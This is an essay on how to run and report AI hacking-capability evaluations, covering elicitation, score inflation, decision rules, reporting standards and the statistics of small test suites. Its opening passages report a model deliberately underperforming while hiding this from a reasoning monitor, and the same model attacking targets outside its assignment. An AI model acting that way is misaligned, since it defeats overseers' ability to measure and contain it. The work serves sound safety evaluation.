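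A model might also fail on purpose. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this from a monitor reading its reasoning. The monitor caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. Because Astra was following instructions, the result doesn't show that it held back in the cyber tests, but testers can't assume they would notice if a model did.

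For these reasons, OpenAI describes its test results as a lower bound on what Astra can do. METR (2026) had a similar problem when it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. It wanted to find an upper limit on the model's abilities, but the tasks were not hard enough to provide one.

Claims about how a model behaves have the same weakness, because a rate of zero in one set-up does not guarantee zero in another. OpenAI reports that Astra never went beyond its authorized target in a test where Sol did so 48% of the time. In a different simulation used by AISI, Astra attacked projects outside its assignment in 60 of 499 attempts, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. When AISI explicitly banned internet access, this fell to two in 500.

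### Picking the best of many configurations

One way to address weak elicitation is to try many configurations and report the best, since an attacker would also use whichever works best. But the highest score often reflects luck as well as a better configuration.

Suppose a model's true success rate is 40% at each of five levels of reasoning effort, and testers run it once on 20 tasks at each level. Each score will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. The highest of the five scores will average about 53%, which is 13 points above the true rate. With 869 tasks, the number in ExploitGym, it would average only about two points above the true rate.

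The scores in OpenAI's launch post are "the maximum at any effort", and reporting the maximum can inflate results. Inflation can't explain Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which it achieved even at the lowest effort OpenAI tested. It matters more for small tests with middling scores, such as the one with 20 newer bugs. Testers can remove the inflation by choosing the best configuration on one set of runs and then measuring its success rate on new runs.

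Combining attempts, as pass@k does, also raises scores. For a model that exploits a bug in 20% of attempts, pass@3 is 49% and pass@5 is 67%. Anthropic reported the best of three attempts on ExploitBench, as Lee and Brumley did, while OpenAI combined five. Anthropic's and OpenAI's scores are therefore not directly comparable.

Inflated scores do little harm when evaluators are deciding whether a model is safe, because they make the model look more dangerous than it is. They do more harm in comparisons between models, where a company can make its new model look better just by trying more configurations of it.

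### The costs of being wrong

A company can mistake a harmless model for a dangerous one (a false alarm) or a dangerous model for a harmless one (a missed danger).

False alarms cause harm. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. It warned that the new checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, and at launch Astra refused to write even the test exploits that defenders use to confirm a bug. If a company restricts a harmless model in this way, defenders lose a useful tool and some bugs stay unfixed for longer.

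A missed danger could do far more harm. OpenAI's scenarios include an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, an attack on critical infrastructure, and a break-in at financial institutions that costs billions of dollars.

If a company can estimate these costs, the sensible rule is to add safeguards whenever

P(dangerous) > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed danger)

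If missing a dangerous model is 20 times as bad as raising a false alarm, the company should act when the probability that the model is dangerous is above 1/21, or about 5%.

Significance tests assume that there is no effect until the evidence is strong, which protects against false alarms. Where missing a dangerous model would do more harm than a false alarm, the company should instead assume that the model may be dangerous until the tests show otherwise.

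The same rule shows how many failures are enough. Suppose experts think there is a 30% chance that a model is dangerous, meaning that it would succeed in 10% of attempts. After ten failures, the probability of danger is

(0.3 × 0.9¹⁰) / (0.3 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.7) ≈ 13%

This is still above 5%, so the company should add the safeguards. It would take 21 failures to bring the probability below the limit, or 214 if a dangerous model would succeed in only 1% of attempts. The calculation assumes good elicitation, and the 30% is a guess, but writing it down lets other people challenge it.

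Safeguards also differ in how much a company gives up by using them. Isolating a model inside the company sacrifices much less than withholding it from the public, so the company should do it at a lower probability of danger. OpenAI did roughly this. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, announced that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level. The company tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements, more than three weeks before concluding that the model had crossed the threshold.

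### A rule fixed in advance

Testers should choose their decision rule before they see the results. Otherwise they can stop after a convenient number of failures, or decide afterwards that a success didn't count. They need different rules to guard against missing a model that has crossed the threshold and against flagging one that hasn't.

One verified success per required target is enough to declare that a model has crossed the threshold. Testers can keep running the model until it succeeds, because a real exploit remains real however many attempts failed before it. The same approach would be a mistake with p-values. But the verification has to be very good. If an automatic grader wrongly accepts 1% of failed attempts, then 299 failed attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one false success. ExploitBench reduces this risk by changing secret values between three rounds and giving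 credit only if an exploit works in all of them. For a decision as consequential as OpenAI's, experts should also reproduce the success on the public version of the software.

Before declaring a model below the threshold, testers need to see it fail a minimum number of times, set according to how many attempts an attacker could afford. They also need a set-up at least as good as the attacker's, including the token budget, tools and any extra training. If the model has neither a verified success nor enough failures, the company should keep provisional safeguards in place and continue testing.

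The rule also has to define its terms. OpenAI set numerical marks for its biology tests, but none for its cyber tests. It could draw up a list of 20 hardened systems before testing and define "many" as five of them. Verified exploits against five systems would then show that the model had crossed the threshold, while exploits against only two would mean that more testing was needed.

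## What a report on an AI cyber evaluation should contain

Outsiders usually can't repeat the tests behind a company's claim that its model is below a danger threshold. They have to judge the tests from the company's report, so the report needs details such as the token budget, the number of interrupted runs and how the grader recognized a success. Several organizations have published standards for running or reporting AI tests, but apparently none has written one for reports on hacking tests.

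### What the existing standards ask for

The closest thing to a reporting standard for AI cyber evaluations is one for chemical and biological evaluations. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 criteria. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and a full point for also meeting all or most of the rest, so outsiders can grade it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) grades three companies' reports this way.

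STREAM's strongest guidance is on how testers interpret their results. A report should say which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, and whether the testers chose those scores before running the test. It should also say what evidence would have changed the conclusion, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and whether they disagreed.

It is weaker on chance error. A report gets half a point for giving a confidence interval and must also state the number of runs to get full credit. For hacking tests, a report should get the half point for stating the number of runs and need the interval only for full credit. Readers can calculate the interval if they know that a model succeeded in 3 of 10 runs, but if they see only an interval, they may not know what it covers.

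One of STREAM's example answers has this problem. In a hypothetical 48-question test, a model averages 47.3% over ten runs, with a 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5%. The standard deviation is 8.2 points, and 2 × 8.2/√10 is 5.2, so the interval apparently reflects only the variation between runs. If the 48 questions are a sample from a larger set, and the model's true success rates on them are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the margin grows from about ±5 points to nearly ±10.

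McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that their standard is for grading the reporting, not the test, so a complete report of a badly flawed test can get full marks. They think it would be "relatively straightforward" to extend the standard to cybersecurity, but nobody seems to have published a cyber version.

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, by Zhu and colleagues, has two main requirements for the quality of tests. An agent should be able to pass a task if and only if it has the skill the task tests, and the grader should record a success if and only if the agent completed the task. The researchers applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks, including Cybench. Seven failed the task requirement, seven failed the grading requirement, and none met every item on reporting.

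Some of the faults were large. On one airline customer-service test, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks, because the right response to an impossible request was to leave the booking unchanged. Changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in one part of another benchmark, which lowered a leading agent's score by 28 points.

The checklist is for people who build or choose benchmarks, so it has no items on the token budget or the effort testers put into elicitation. It is voluntary, but some researchers use it. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), for example, checks its own benchmark against the list and names the lack of a human comparison as the main gap.

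NIST has two relevant documents. NIST AI 800-2 is a voluntary guide to automated benchmark tests. NIST released a first draft in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. One comment, *NIST benchmark reliability*, argues that the guide should treat reliability as a goal of testing alongside accuracy. NIST AI 800-3, published in February, is a non-binding report on statistical methods.

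In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked for comments on another draft. Uplift is how much an AI system improves what people can do. Tests of agents working alone don't measure it, although many real attackers would probably work alongside a model.

In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of institutes from nine countries and the EU, published *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside testers. The guide, which still cites the January draft of NIST AI 800-2, recommends several trials per task, full logs and a calculation of statistical power. It does not cover tests of agents, which include most of the important hacking tests. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network's members were still discussing the challenges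 of testing agents when they met in July.

| | STREAM | Agentic Benchmark Checklist | Network guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | For full credit | No separate item | Yes |
| Statistical uncertainty | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on time or tokens | For full credit | No | Mainly reasoning effort |
| Checks for false successes | Only how grading works | Yes, in detail | Yes |
| Contamination | No | Yes | Yes |
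| Interpretation fixed in advance | For full credit | No | Yes |

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has the most legal weight. Signing it is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. According to the Network, Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, this means that the score reflects the model's ability and not a flaw in the test, that it is informative about the real world, and that other testers could get the same result. These are the right goals, but a company can't work out from the three terms alone whether to run five trials or 500.

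### How to spend 400 runs

Suppose testers are limited to 400 runs. They could run 40 tasks ten times each or 80 tasks five times each, and they can use Miller's variance formula to work out which option gives the lower variance.

Let pᵢ be the model's true success rate on task i. The part of the variance that comes from the choice of tasks is then Var(pᵢ). A single run has a variance of pᵢ(1−pᵢ), so the average of k runs has a variance of pᵢ(1−pᵢ)/k. For n tasks, the formula becomes

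Var(score) = (Var(pᵢ) + E[pᵢ(1−pᵢ)]/k) / n

where E means the average over tasks. The square root of this variance is the standard error, and the 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error.

Imagine that the model succeeds 20% of the time on half the tasks and 80% of the time on the rest. Var(pᵢ) is then 0.3² = 0.09, and pᵢ(1−pᵢ) is 0.16 for every task. With 40 tasks and ten runs, the variance is (0.09 + 0.016)/40 = 0.00265, so the standard error is 5.1 percentage points. Other ways to split the 400 runs give these results:

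| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 7.0 points |
| 40 | 10 | 5.1 points |
| 80 | 5 | 3.9 points |
| 400 | 1 | 2.5 points |

More tasks are always better here. If N is the total number of runs, then n = N/k, and the formula becomes

Var(score) = (k × Var(pᵢ) + E[pᵢ(1−pᵢ)]) / N

For a fixed N, the variance can't fall as k increases.

This assumes that new tasks are free. In practice, an expert may need days to build and check one. If the budget has to cover both tasks and runs, the best number of runs per task is

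k = √( (E[pᵢ(1−pᵢ)] / Var(pᵢ)) × (cost of a task / cost of a run) )

In the same example, if a task costs $900 and a run costs $16, the best k is √(1.78 × 56.25) = 10. Ten runs per task can therefore be sensible when tasks are expensive.

If the testers care only about the tasks in the suite, Var(pᵢ) drops out of the calculation, and the standard error is √(0.16/400), or 2 points, for any of these splits. NIST warns that two models can differ significantly on a particular benchmark without differing significantly on the wider set of tasks it represents, so testers should state whether their results describe the benchmark or the wider set.

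Even when tasks are cheap, testers should run each one at least twice, because a single run per task can't separate a model's inconsistency from differences in task difficulty. NIST gives an example from two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On questions about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent, but some questions were much harder than others. On questions about logical arguments, difficulty varied less but the models were less consistent, so repeating runs would reduce the error more than on the table questions.

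**Related tasks.** The formula treats the tasks as independent. If they come in groups of m similar tasks, such as bugs in the same program, the variance grows by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where ρ is the correlation between the results of two tasks in the same group. CyberGym has an average of eight tasks per software project. If ρ were 0.2, the variance would be 2.4 times as large, and the margin of error at a score of 85% would rise from ±1.8 points to ±2.8. Miller therefore advises testers to calculate the standard error from groups when tasks are related. A test with 1,000 tasks from five programs is much smaller than it looks.

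### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Many reports give each model's score with its own margin of error and leave readers to compare them. This wastes information if both models attempted the same tasks, because a hard task tends to lower both scores without changing the difference between them.

Suppose model B succeeds 10 points more often than model A on every task, with a success rate of 30% instead of 20% on some tasks and 90% instead of 80% on the rest. Each model gets ten runs on each of 40 tasks. If we treat the scores as two separate samples, each has a standard error of about 5.1 points and their difference has a standard error of 7.3, so a 10-point gap could easily be luck (p is about 0.17).

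A paired comparison subtracts A's score from B's on each task and then averages the differences. Its variance is

(Var(dᵢ) + (E[aᵢ(1−aᵢ)] + E[bᵢ(1−bᵢ)])/k) / n

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the true success rates of A and B on task i, and dᵢ is the difference between them. Here dᵢ is the same for every task, so its variance is zero. The standard error falls from 7.3 points to 2.8, and the p-value to about 0.0003, with no additional runs.

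Pairing also makes the number of tasks less important. In this example, 80 tasks with five runs each would be no better than 40 with ten. If the gap varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, using 80 tasks instead of 40 would reduce the standard error only modestly, from 4.2 points to 3.6.

Outsiders can do this calculation only if the report gives results for each task. Two averages aren't enough.

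NIST AI 800-3 goes a step further with generalized linear mixed models, which use all the results at once to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty. In the simplest version,

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

so a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and one whose ability is one unit higher succeeds 73% of the time. Using data from 22 models, NIST found that this method gave similar scores to ordinary averages but narrower intervals. The difficulty estimates can also expose faulty tasks. The drawback is that the method needs more assumptions, which are hard to check with only a few dozen tasks.

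### Why the usual interval fails in small samples

The usual 95% interval for a success rate p from n runs is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

The usual confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results roughly follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that AI tests are often too small for this.

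The formula's failure is easiest to see when the success rate is near 0% or 100%. If a model succeeds in ten of ten runs, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which shows no uncertainty, while the exact method gives 69% to 100%. If the model succeeds in one of ten runs, the formula gives −9% to 29%, even though a success rate can't be negative.

These intervals also contain the true value much less often than they should. A model with a true success rate of 90% will succeed in all ten runs 35% of the time, and the formula's interval will then exclude the true rate. Overall, the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only about 65% of the time.

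The formula works well with 60 independent runs and a true success rate near 50%, so "a few hundred" is a cautious threshold. But many important hacking results come from about ten runs or have success rates near 0 or 100%. For those, testers should use the exact method or a Bayesian interval. If testers assume beforehand that all success rates are equally likely, the 95% Bayesian interval for ten successes in ten runs is 72% to 99.8%.

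### A list of what to report

A report on an AI cyber evaluation should contain the following:

1. The claim and the decision rule, and whether the testers fixed both before they saw the results. Readers can't judge the evidence without knowing what it is meant to show.
2. The exact model and scaffold, including the version, reasoning effort, active safeguards and the company that hosted the model. The Network warns that the same model can perform differently with different hosts.
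3. The budget for each run in tokens, time, turns and money, and the success rate at smaller budgets. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the model lacked the skill or ran out of tokens.
4. The tasks, including how many there were, where they came from, how the testers chose them and which ones are related. Readers need this to judge how far the score applies beyond the suite.
5. Trials and exclusions. The report should give the number of runs that started, finished, were interrupted and had to be repeated, because an outage can look like a failure or a refusal.
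6. Results for each task, such as "4 of 5". An average of 50% could mean that the model always solves half the tasks or that it solves every task half the time. Task results also let readers compare the model with later ones.
7. Confidence intervals, with the method and the kind of uncertainty they cover. If the claim is about a difference between models, the difference needs an interval of its own.
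8. How the testers verified successes, including how many they checked by hand and how many they rejected. They should also test an agent that does nothing, since it ought to score zero.
9. Contamination checks. Readers need to know when the tasks became public, when the model's training data ends and whether the agent could look anything up.
10. Elicitation effort, including who worked on it, for how long and on which tasks. A run of failures after one afternoon's work is much weaker evidence of safety than the same run after six weeks.
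11. Known faults, and whether each one probably raised or lowered the score.

Testers should use different tasks for elicitation and for the reported score, or they may tune their prompts to the answers. The Network suggests, as a starting point, using 70 to 80% of the tasks for tuning and the rest for the final score. In a suite of 40, that would leave 8 to 12 tasks and a margin of error of roughly ±20 points. The guide notes that the absolute number of tasks matters more than the percentage. For a small suite, it would be better to tune on an old public benchmark and save all the private tasks for the final score.

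### The list applied to an invented evaluation

The models, tasks and results in this example are invented. A company wants to know whether its new model, Heron 2, is so much better at hacking than Heron 1 that it needs stricter safeguards.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim and decision rule | Keep the current safeguards only if the 95% interval for Heron 2's gain lies entirely below 10 points. An outside auditor received this rule before testing. |
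| Model and scaffold | Final versions of both models, with high reasoning effort, cyber safeguards off and the same scaffold |
| Budget | 20 million tokens per run, about $25. Heron 2 scored 46% at 10 million tokens and 51% at 20 million. |
| Tasks | 60 private tasks on 60 different programs, meant to represent a wider set |
| Trials and exclusions | Five runs per task and model. Server errors interrupted seven runs, and the testers repeated all seven. |
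| Results for each task | Heron 2 had 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 successes on 18, 6, 5, 5, 8 and 18 tasks. An appendix lists every task for both models. |
| Intervals | Heron 2: 51% (40% to 62%). Heron 1: 45%. Paired gain: 6 points (−1 to 13). |
| Success verification | Experts read the logs of 50 of the 288 successes, chosen at random, and found no false ones. An agent that did nothing scored zero. |
| Contamination | The testers wrote the tasks after both models' training data ended. No internet access, and a new flag for every run. |
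| Elicitation | Two engineers spent three weeks on 15 practice tasks and gave both models equal time. |
| Known faults | The token budget was too small, which lowered the scores. No human defenders were watching, which probably raised them. |

The interval for the 6-point gain extends to 13 points, above the limit of 10, so the company has to strengthen its safeguards. The gain isn't statistically significant (p is about 0.11), but that doesn't show that the new model is no more dangerous than the old one.

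Readers can check the interval from the standard deviation of the gains on individual tasks, which is 28.6 points. With 60 tasks, the margin is 2 × 28.6/√60, or about 7.4 points, which gives the range from −1 to 13. If the company had ignored the pairing, the margin would have been about ±15 points.

They can also estimate how many more tasks might change the decision. If the gain stayed at 6 points, the company would need a margin below ±4 points to keep the old safeguards. That would take about 60 × (7.4/4)² ≈ 205 tasks, and the runs would cost about $51,000 instead of $15,000.

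The entry on verification is the weakest. The testers found no false successes in the 50 logs they read, which is compatible with a false rate of up to about 6%, or 17 of the 288 successes. If all 17 belonged to Heron 2, its lead would almost disappear. The testers could settle this by reading the other 238 logs, which may well be cheaper than running more tasks. The small token budget could instead make Heron 2 look weaker than it is. Heron 2 was still improving when its runs hit the limit, so the report can't claim to have measured its full ability.

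### Does this cost too much?

Most items on the list take little effort to report, because testers already know how many runs they started and what budget they set. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for their own standard and found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria. They also provide a three-page template.

More tasks, more runs, better elicitation and expert review all cost money, and the Network doesn't say which of these a tester with little money should put first. Reporting the results for each task, the exclusions and the budget is probably the best place to start, because it lets others do the analysis. A report with five runs per task and complete counts is more useful than one with 20 runs per task and only an average.

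A small developer may not need to repeat a large evaluation. STREAM allows a company whose model is well behind the best models to compare it with a stronger model instead of with human experts. The same approach could work for hacking tests if both models get the same tasks and budget.

A report can also look rigorous without being rigorous. Schloegel and colleagues note that a statistical test makes little sense with only a few trials, yet some fuzzing researchers have treated three as enough. An auditor should therefore check whether the answers support the claim, not just whether every row has an entry.

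### What can stay secret?

Some details are dangerous to publish. For example, a log may contain a working exploit for a bug that nobody has fixed. Publishing private tasks would ruin them for future tests, and companies have commercial reasons to protect their scaffolds.

McCaslin and colleagues have a reasonable solution. The company leaves sensitive details out of the public report and gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, whose statement then appears in the report. For a cyber evaluation, the division could look like this:

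| Publish | Give only to governments or auditors |
|---|---|
| The claim, decision rule and conclusion | Working exploits and details of unfixed bugs |
| The number, type and general difficulty of the tasks | The tasks and their solutions |
| Results for each task, under code names | Full logs of the runs |
| The budget, trials, exclusions and intervals | Unreleased scaffold code |
| The hours and general methods used for elicitation | Methods for getting around safeguards |
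| Known faults and their likely effect | Faults that would help someone cheat on the test |

The developers of the affected software should also receive the details of any unfixed bugs.

Little in the left-hand column would help an attacker. Knowing that a model solved "task 17" in four of five runs doesn't reveal what task 17 is. The budget is slightly more sensitive, since it shows roughly what budget a successful attack might need, but attackers could find that out by trying. The need to keep exploits secret is therefore a poor reason to withhold the number of trials.

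The auditor's statement should say which logs the auditor read, how many successes it checked, whether it recalculated the intervals, and what it disagreed with. "We shared our results with a government institute" is not enough, because it doesn't show that the institute checked them. Readers still have to trust the auditor, so the report should also say who paid for the audit.

### Is there enough time before a release?

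Companies often test models on tight schedules, and a long report could delay a release or, more likely, come out after it. But testers can write most of the report before they have the model, because the claim, decision rule, tasks, budget, number of trials and method of analysis don't depend on the results. The Network describes a form of preregistration in which testers prepare and approve the experiments and a draft report before they get access to the model. They then add the numbers and explain anything that went wrong.

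Reading logs and repeating interrupted runs take time. If the testers can't finish before the release, they can publish a provisional report that marks the missing items "not done" and gives a date for the final version. The company should then choose safeguards that allow for bad results from the unfinished checks. STREAM asks how long staff had to consider the results, which is useful here because readers should probably put less trust in a conclusion reached in an afternoon.
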